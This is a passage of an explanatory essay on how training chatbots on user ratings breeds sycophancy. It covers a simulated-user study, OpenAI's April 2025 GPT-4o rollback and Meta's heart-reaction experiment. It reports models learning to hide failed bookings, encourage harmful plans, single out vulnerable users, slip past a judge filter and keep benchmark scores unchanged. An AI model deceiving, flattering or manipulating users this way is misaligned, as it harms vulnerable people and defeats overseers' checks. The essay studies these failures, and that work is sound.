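Each round thus uses on-policy data, that is, replies from the very version that is about to change. The training method was KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It suits thumbs data because it needs neither pairs of responses nor a separate reward model. KTO first measures how much more likely a response has become, compared with a fixed reference copy of the model:

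$$\rho(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs have equal weight, the losses for a single response are

$$L_{\text{up}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - \rho)\big)$$

Here $z$ is an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference overall. Training reduces the loss by raising $\rho$ above $z$ for responses with a thumbs-up and lowering it below $z$ for those with a thumbs-down. Since $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, a response whose $\rho$ is already far on the correct side of $z$ has little further influence on training.

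This procedure includes no instruction to manipulate anyone. KTO can only reinforce or discourage replies that the model produces, and the starting model behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

### What the models learned

Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected a harmful reply to earn better ratings than an honest one. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could game.

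| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Support for the plan | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Replies that didn't mention an error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
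| Advice: the user is unsure about a harmful step, such as trying a cigarette | The conversation after they had taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users took the step |
| Politics: the user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep the inventory straight so that no one would notice.

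The same thing happened with three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the experiment used simple fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations instead of KTO and gave similar results, but more slowly. Williams and colleagues conclude that the feedback caused the problem and that a stronger training method would make the manipulation more effective.

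Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost never led the model to drop the harmful advice. It nearly always justified the advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. They don't treat these passages as proof of intent, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

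### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction probably wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most users now gave good ratings to sound advice, and only a minority, the "gameable" users, rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with background information about the user, like the memory that some chatbots keep. For gameable users, it described someone gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

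Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of gameable users got smaller. If the model had given everyone the same kind of reply, training would have favored replies that suited the majority. The background information let it tailor its replies and get high ratings from both groups.

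This would be hard to spot from averages. If the model gave harmful advice to the gameable 2% of users and nobody else, about 20 in 1,000 random conversations would contain it. An A/B test on ratings would favour the new version, because those users would like it better and the others would notice no difference.

The word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to identify, so the team tried other clues, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the users' backgrounds differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model picked up the harmful behaviour faster than before, possibly because the description of a gullible person had made it more careful at first. In another version, both groups started from identical situations, and the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75%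 of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so users outside the vulnerable group can also get harmful advice by mistake.

### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tested continued safety training as a remedy, mixing examples from two public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. One plausible reason is that the safety examples came from other kinds of conversation, so they rarely conflicted with what the simulated users rewarded.

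The team then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with anything scored above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere, and the model still learned harmful behaviour.

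In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions stated that the user couldn't see it and that hiding an error counted as deception, but it still let much of this steering through. A user would soon discover a missing booking, but might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged the trip because the booking had failed.

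Filtering fell short in the therapy and politics settings for a different reason. The judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those that passed were much less harmful than the model's usual output, but training on these borderline conversations still led the model to produce openly harmful replies. A filter can therefore work as designed on each conversation without controlling what the model learns from the ones that remain.

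### Benchmarks that missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained only on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Models trained on the extra safety data sometimes scored better than the original, even though they still encouraged harmful plans in the therapy setting.

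The harmful habits spread beyond the situations in which the model had learned them. For instance, the model trained in the advice setting also lied about failed bookings. But the sycophancy tests consist of quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and none of the tests contained the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

A language model that judges conversations like those in training can catch the more obvious cases. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. Like the filter, the judge may also miss subtle steering.

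### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to these experiments is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and in the therapy setting those instructions decided who would reward encouragement. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, simulated users who took a harmful step always had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. Training on rewards like these will favour harmful replies, so the experiments can't show how often real users would teach a model to behave this way.

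Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They also argue that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because a model can learn to give harmful replies if a small minority of users reward them and something in the conversation identifies those users. They give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people like to hear their views confirmed, and many rate an answer before its consequences become clear. Users also can't rate what they can't see, such as a failed tool call, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Repeating the experiment on real people would have been expensive and, with subjects such as addiction and violence, ethically doubtful.

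This reply is convincing for the booking setting, where every user lacks the same information and nobody has to be unusually vulnerable. It is weaker for therapy, because the therapy experiment assumes that vulnerable users consistently reward encouragement, and its simulated users score every reply. Real ratings are rarer and noisier. The experiments can't show whether a signal from 2% of users would get lost in that noise or survive in a product with hundreds of millions of users. They are stronger evidence about what happens once such feedback exists, because Williams and colleagues didn't build in the targeting by favourite colour, the switch from lying to steering, or the unchanged benchmark scores.

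Williams and colleagues cited the user study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. They thought it probably understated the danger, since paid raters should be harder to exploit than users. Chandna and colleagues have since questioned the study, which weakens that support. Carroll is an author of both the criticism and the paper by Williams and colleagues. He and his co-authors still regard the general risk as real, and write that it has already occurred in production systems as a result of training on user feedback.

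## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, is the best-documented case of a product that became more sycophantic after its maker trained it on user feedback. OpenAI released an update to the model on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It explained the episode in a short statement on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a second post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes how OpenAI trains and reviews its updates. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives an account from inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

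### How a version called HH won

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one model. In April, engineers trained many versions in slightly different ways, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some ChatGPT users. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. The product team already treated daily and weekly return rates as an important measure.

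The A/B test is one of four kinds of review that OpenAI describes.

| Review | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | High scores |
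| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and people who are strongly influenced by flattery usually aren't malicious. OpenAI also had tests for invented facts and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

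Some AI experts were astonished that the company had no such test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues had published theirs in 2023. A standard test might not have caught everything. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often kept their old scores on sycophancy tests while encouraging harmful plans. But those models misbehaved in particular situations, whereas HH flattered people so freely that even a crude test would probably have detected it.

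### The testers' objection

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the expert testing, which staff call a "vibe check". A member of that team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, partly because some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. This would mean that the people who decided on the launch had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, whereas the employees say the testers had already identified the fault. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if the Slack discussion never reached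 the formal review, but the Times doesn't report what anyone wrote there or who read it.

According to both accounts, OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and it now calls this the wrong decision. It has not said who approved the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, lists this among the questions OpenAI has yet to answer, along with how the update scored on internal tests and what scores it needed for release.

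### Five days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It expected users to notice little and did not proactively announce the update, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. In a more worrying exchange, according to Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

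By Sunday, the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the wording before and after the change, which a user had extracted from the chatbot. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

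A new system prompt takes effect quickly because it doesn't change the model's weights. For the same reason, it can't remove a tendency the model learned in training, and it works only as far as the model follows it. OpenAI therefore began replacing the model on Monday with the previous version, an update from late March known internally as GG. The replacement took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that by Tuesday afternoon free users had the earlier version back and paying users were still waiting.

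### How a new reward weakens an old one

OpenAI believes that the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with changes to memory and fresher data, weakened the primary signal that had restrained sycophancy. It doesn't explain what that signal measures. The company still defends using these ratings, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but concedes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

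A weighted sum like the one in the first section shows how a new reward can weaken the primary signal even if nobody touches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the users' predicted reaction has the weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

A candid answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.2 with users. A flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. Their totals are

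$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.6 - 0.4w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.4 + 0.5w$$

and they are equal when $0.2 = 0.9w$, so at $w \approx 0.22$. Above this weight the flattering answer earns more, although the primary signal still prefers the candid one and still makes up over three quarters of the total.

The change in the model's behaviour is more gradual than this threshold suggests. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of $\beta = 0.05$, the formula from the first section gives the share of flattering answers after training:

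| Weight on users | Candid total | Flattering total | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 62% |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 80% |

At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still has the higher total, but the model now flatters the user in two answers out of five. A developer who only checked which answer scored higher would think the new reward had done no harm.

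The same arithmetic shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened. With a weight of 0.15 on users, the candid answer leads by 0.54 to 0.475. A different change, better memory, could let the flattering answer mention the user's own projects, so that it looks more helpful and its primary score rises from 0.4 to 0.5. With that change alone and no weight on users, the candid answer still leads, by 0.6 to 0.5. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.56 to 0.54. An engineer who tested each change separately, as OpenAI does before combining them, would have approved both.

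OpenAI has not disclosed how it weights or scales its rewards, or whether it simply adds them up, so nobody outside the company can work out how close GPT-4o was to such a threshold before April, or how far past it HH went.

### Training on side-by-side choices

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on user feedback before it added the thumbs reward. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. People involved in the training told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Internally, OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) contains the opening of the Journal article, and *As Google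 Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the article at length.

One of these people said that OpenAI trained a language model to have the same preferences as users in these comparisons, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". This is the classic method with users in place of paid raters and far more data.

Side-by-side choices avoid the topic shortcut of thumbs data, but one of the two answers can still be more flattering than the other, and a small preference for it is enough. Suppose users pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. Six points above an even split is about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature in Anthropic's preference data. A reward model trained on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss will learn a gap in score of

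$$\log\frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 0.24$$

With $\beta = 1$, a model that began by flattering users 50% of the time would end up doing so 56% of the time, which is also how often users choose the flattering response. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would end up flattering them 92% of the time.

The early results fit the view that user signals reward what people like about an answer. According to the Journal, pre-release versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This was a weak check on the method, since LM Arena ranks models by which answers visitors prefer, and OpenAI had trained the model to give answers that users prefer. Engineers nevertheless kept using the signals in later updates because of this success, although some staff had warned that relying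 on them too much could make the model unsafe.

The approach also appears to have helped the business. One person who worked on the model described a "wow" bump in daily active users. But OpenAI was changing many other things in 2024 and 2025, and it has not published a controlled comparison like the one Meta ran with heart reactions.

The Journal's account relies on unnamed insiders. The newspaper repeated the central claim in February 2026, again citing people involved in the training, in an article that Mint carried as *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions LUPO, and the second mentions side-by-side choices only as one of the measures in an A/B test. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, which doesn't contradict the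 report.

It is also unclear how new the thumbs reward was. OpenAI's first post describes thumbs data as part of how the company generally teaches its models, while the second describes it as an additional reward introduced with this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to choose examples for fine-tuning. Willison, an independent software developer, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to have only just started using the ratings as a reward after collecting them for years.

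### What caused the flattery

OpenAI's explanation is cautious. It calls itself an "early assessment", says that each of the changes "may have played a part", and describes the effect of user feedback as "likely". OpenAI published it four days after the rollback began and has not published a firmer version since. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that several teams examined what went into HH and traced the problem to the company giving too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked. They don't say how the teams established this. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, also blamed the handling of user feedback, saying on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance". These statements agree, but they all come from people at OpenAI who had seen the same internal evidence, so they count for less than three independent findings would.

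OpenAI later said that the system prompt's line about matching the user's vibe had not caused the update's problems. Many readers had blamed the line after Aidan McLaughlin, who works on model design at OpenAI, said that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Willison noted OpenAI's statement in a correction, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

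Memory is harder to rule out. OpenAI has seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. The models that Williams and colleagues trained used the kind of background information that memory can store to single out vulnerable users. If something similar happened in ChatGPT, it could have affected a few users greatly while barely changing the average, and a company looking for a broad increase would miss it.

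GG, the version OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH, was reportedly sycophantic too, which is the main difficulty for the explanation that one new reward spoiled a good model. OpenAI said at the time that users were back on a version with more balanced responses. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the "last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, and GG was one of those. The Journal, in the article that Mint carried, also reports that the restored model remained sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

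An early sign of trouble came in March, when Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. GG only came out late that month, so some of these users had probably been talking to an even older version.

If the thumbs reward first appeared in HH, it can't explain the behaviour of GG or earlier models. LUPO could, since OpenAI had used it on GPT-4o from before the model's release. Ordinary preference data from paid raters could too, since it can also favour agreement. Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause. OpenAI trains each update partly on ideal responses written by existing models, so if some of those models were sycophantic, the new one could have learned sycophancy from them before it was trained on any reward. OpenAI hasn't said whether this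 happened.

An ablation, in which a developer retrains the model with one ingredient left out and measures what changes, would settle much of this. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI names would take eight models, including one with none of the changes. If flattery rose by about the same amount whenever the thumbs reward was present, with or without the other changes, the reward would be the main cause. If it rose only in the model with all three, OpenAI's suspicion about the combination would be right. If all eight models flattered their users, the problem would predate the update. OpenAI may have run such tests, but it has published none, and Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

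On present evidence, the thumbs reward probably made HH more sycophantic than GG. OpenAI blamed its own use of customers' ratings despite strong commercial reasons not to, and laboratory work shows such a reward can have this effect. How much of the difference it explains is unknown. The reward is less likely to explain GPT-4o's sycophancy as a whole.

### Two separate failures

A sycophantic model reached the public because training produced one and OpenAI then chose to release it. The evidence is much stronger for the second cause, the decision to release it. OpenAI admits that it launched HH based on the A/B test, despite its testers' doubts, and employees independently told the Times the same, so no ablation is needed to establish this. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, likewise calls the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem".

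The two failures are connected because the A/B test counted the same thumbs-ups that training had rewarded. HH passed the test because users did like it. Georgetown Law calls the episode reward hacking, which is fair if the thumbs reward was meant to help people. But OpenAI measured users' preferences correctly and then mistakenly treated them as a sign that the answers were good.

Either failure can occur without the other. Even if OpenAI had never trained on user feedback, A/B testing could have made the released model more flattering. If OpenAI had built five candidates that differed in flattery by chance, and users always preferred the most flattering one, that one would win the A/B test. It would be on average about 1.2 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. Unlike training on a reward, this selection can't go beyond the most flattering model that engineers happened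 to build.

In the reverse case, with the thumbs reward in place but testers able to veto the launch, HH would not have been released. Whether OpenAI had anything better to release would have depended on its other candidates. If they had all been trained with the same reward, the remaining choice would have been to keep GG.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised afterwards concern how it selects models for launch, not the reward used to train them. In its second post, OpenAI said it would treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised evaluations for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, better A/B tests, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers. In its first post, it had promised changes to training, including revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".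 OpenAI didn't say that it would stop training on user signals, and later in 2025 Altman asked staff to make better use of them.

The promise about long-term satisfaction follows from the first post's diagnosis that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This diagnosis fits thumbs, which record a reaction to a single answer, but it fits the A/B test less well, because people reportedly also came back to HH more often. A return the next day is still fairly short-term, and OpenAI hasn't said how long the test ran, so people might have tired of HH after a few weeks. But a company would naturally use return visits to measure longer-term satisfaction, and here both they and the thumbs favored HH.

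### Whether complaints corrected the error

OpenAI shipped a bad update, users objected, and the company decided to withdraw it within two days of completing the rollout. Users' reactions helped cause the problem and then led OpenAI to fix it. On an optimistic view, if companies respond this fast, training on feedback might need little more than a quick way to undo mistakes. OpenAI makes a modest version of this argument when it says that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone that its tests miss.

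OpenAI acted quickly, and HH would have done more harm if the company had waited. But users in the A/B test had liked HH, and the correction came from a different kind of feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who objected as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and they objected in public, with screenshots that others could read and imitate. OpenAI says it also looked at internal signals that weekend, but it doesn't say whether thumbs ratings had dropped. If they had stayed high, a system that learned only from ratings would have continued in the same direction.

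An average can hide a large number of unhappy users. Suppose that 95% of users prefer the new version's answer 55% of the time, while the other 5% prefer it only 10% of the time. The new version still wins 52.75% of all comparisons. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so 5% would be 25 million people, enough to produce a flood of complaints on X and Reddit. This may partly explain why the public reaction differed from the A/B test result. Another possible reason is that users liked the praise until they saw ChatGPT giving the same praise to everybody else.

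Complaints also depend on people noticing that something is wrong. HH flattered users so blatantly that they competed to get ridiculous compliments out of it. OpenAI responded by restoring GG, which also flattered people, but less obviously. The people who wrote to Altman in March were delighted with what ChatGPT had told them, so only a reader who doubted those claims would have seen their messages as a warning. Georgetown Law cites experts who fear that sycophancy will become more skilful and harder to detect. If a company trains away only the flattery that users object to, the flattery they believe will remain, so relying on complaints could contribute to this problem.

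Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters don't attribute the cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, and how far ChatGPT caused such crises is disputed. But they describe people who returned to ChatGPT for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer of 2025. For most of that time, the default model was the one OpenAI had brought back in response to complaints.

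## Meta's experiment with heart reactions, 2025

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April update, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed. Meta published a cleaner test that summer. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model for Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' heart reactions, and each went to randomly chosen users. The version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with zero weight. It also scored lower on helpfulness and said goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

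### The case for users over paid raters

Paid raters follow guidelines that researchers write, so a model trained on their judgements learns what researchers think users want. Han and colleagues argue that this approach fails in a product with a very large public, whose goals, circumstances and values differ from the raters'. They say the real aim is to be useful to users, delight them and earn their trust, and that satisfying raters is only a stand-in for this. They call a heart reaction a practical proxy for user satisfaction and don't claim that it measures satisfaction directly.

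The argument is strong where users know something that raters don't. Someone who asks for a birthday message knows the friend who will read it, while a rater sees only the text. User feedback also covers the prompts people really send, in their real proportions. If the argument is right, it undermines the common practice of checking user feedback against raters' judgments. Xu and colleagues, for example, counted every disagreement between BlenderBot's users and crowdworkers as a mistake by the users.

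The case for user feedback is weaker when users ask because they don't know the answer. Someone who wants to know a drug's side effects can judge the reply no better than a rater can, and less well than a rater who has time to look them up. The people who react may also differ from other users. Leaving a heart on Meta AI requires pressing and holding a message, and only about one message in a thousand gets one. The complaint that raters don't represent users applies to this small group too.

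### Why hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They concede that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". To test the correlation with satisfaction, they compared hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs with retention, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after the first day of use. They used a logistic regression to estimate how the share of first-day responses with each reaction related to the odds of returning, controlling for factors including how many prompts the person had sent that day and how many images they had asked for.

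The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The last column below converts the results into probabilities for a hypothetical group in which 30% would otherwise return.

| First-day reaction, 10 percentage points more common | Odds of returning multiplied by | Share who return |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

These are correlations, and people who enjoy treating a chatbot as a friend may both leave more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of its answers. Controlling for the number of prompts removes only part of this difference between users.

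Even if the effect were causal, it would be tiny. Ten percentage points is a huge change for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives. The 28% gain in the live test raised the heart rate by only 0.028 points, which according to the regression would multiply the odds of returning by about $1.08^{0.0028} = 1.0002$. Retention of 30% would become 30.005%. So the regression gives some reason to prefer hearts to thumbs as a signal, but almost none to expect that more hearts will keep more users. Han and colleagues don't report retention for the three versions, so we can't check this against the live test.

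### A model that predicts hearts

The reward model started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label for whether the response received a heart. At the natural rate, a million examples would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10%, or 100,000 hearts.

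This makes the raw predictions far too high. The reward model gave the version trained without hearts an average score of 0.022, which would mean a heart on 2.2% of responses, but the true rate was about 0.1%. The scores are still useful for ranking responses and comparing models.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen response without one 85% of the time. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Since the two responses usually come from different conversations, part of this accuracy may come from recognising the topic.

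In a harder test, Han and colleagues checked whether the reward model could forecast the effect of a new version of the chatbot. They took ten earlier versions, none optimised for hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. The correlation is strong but imprecise because there were only ten versions, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The published plot omits the numbers on its axes, so readers can't see how much the versions differed.

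Because of this correlation, Han and colleagues propose using the score as a release gate, one of several checks that can block a new model. Such a gate could block a good change, because the score mainly rewards a positive tone. A model that replaced flattery with plain answers would probably get fewer hearts, so a company trying to undo an update like OpenAI's HH might have to overrule its own gate.

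### Three weights

Each version had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. The 70-billion-parameter model being trained wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, and training used the one that the relevant reward model scored highest. A penalty limited drift from the starting model. Training each version took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

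Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The heart and "bye" rates below come from live use, while the other figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million responses, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
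| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted heart score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while the real gains were 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions were a little high but within the margin of error that Han and colleagues report for the live results. The model thus mostly learned behavior that users did reward with hearts, and there is no clear sign that training favored responses that scored well on the reward model but didn't appeal to users.

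### Checking the significance test

Han and colleagues use a standard test for the difference between two proportions. Write $\hat p_t$ and $\hat p_c$ for the heart rates of the new version and the baseline, $\hat p$ for their average, and $N$ for the number of prompts in each group:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_t - \hat p_c}{\sqrt{2\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N}}$$

For the moderate version, with a million prompts per group, this gives

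$$z = \frac{0.001097 - 0.001}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.0010485 \times 0.9989515 \,/\, 1{,}000{,}000}} = \frac{0.000097}{0.0000458} \approx 2.12$$

If the two versions were equally likely to earn hearts, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3.4% of the time, which matches the published figure. The difference narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold for significance, which corresponds to $z = 1.96$. For the aggressive version, $z$ is 5.87 and the probability is about four in a billion.

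The formula assumes that every prompt is an independent trial. But Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and one user can send many prompts. Some people leave hearts often and most never do, so a group that happens to contain a few more people who leave them often will have a higher rate of hearts whichever model it gets. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) randomly split Facebook users into groups that had received the same product, so every difference between groups was due to chance. After two weeks of data, an analysis that treated each search result shown as independent found a "significant" difference in nearly half of the comparisons, instead of the expected 5%.

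The size of the problem depends on two numbers. Let $\nu$ be the average number of observations that come from the same user as a given observation, counting itself, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two reactions from one user. If repeated users are the only source of dependence, the true variance is larger than the formula's by a factor of

$$1 + (\nu - 1)\,\rho$$

In the three Facebook datasets that Bakshy and Eckles used, $\nu$ was between 18.5 and 35.5. Han and colleagues don't give a value for Meta AI, so this calculation uses 20 as an illustration. The moderate result stops being significant once the factor exceeds $(2.12/1.96)^2 \approx 1.17$, which requires a $\rho$ of only 0.009. For $\rho$ to be that high, people who have left one heart would have to leave them on about 1% of their other responses, compared with 0.1% for the average user. That seems very likely, so the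 9.7% gain may well not be significant when the test allows for repeated users. For the aggressive version to lose significance, people who have left one heart would have to leave them on over 40% of their other responses, which is hard to believe for such a rare reaction.

The moderate version may still have had a real effect. It gave hearts a third of the weight that the aggressive version did and had about a third of the gain, as one would expect if the effect were proportional to the weight. But the evidence that training on hearts increases them comes mainly from the aggressive version, which also had the worst side effects.

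### A warmer tone, and where it paid

The most visible change was that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. A separate sentiment classifier also rated them as more positive. Length barely changed, falling by 2% in the aggressive version, so users weren't rewarding longer answers.

In one published comparison, a user thanks the chatbot. The baseline response tells the user to take care and have a wonderful rest of the day, while the response with the higher predicted heart score wishes the user a blessed day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". In another comparison, the user is having a bad day, and the two responses begin almost identically. The baseline ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The higher-scoring response is more encouraging. It says that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources instead of ending with a question.

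The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where hearts were also most common in the training data. The gain is therefore a poor measure of whether the chatbot got better at other tasks, such as explaining a tax form. But everyone uses the same model, so the tone can also change for people who never leave a heart.

### The goodbye habit

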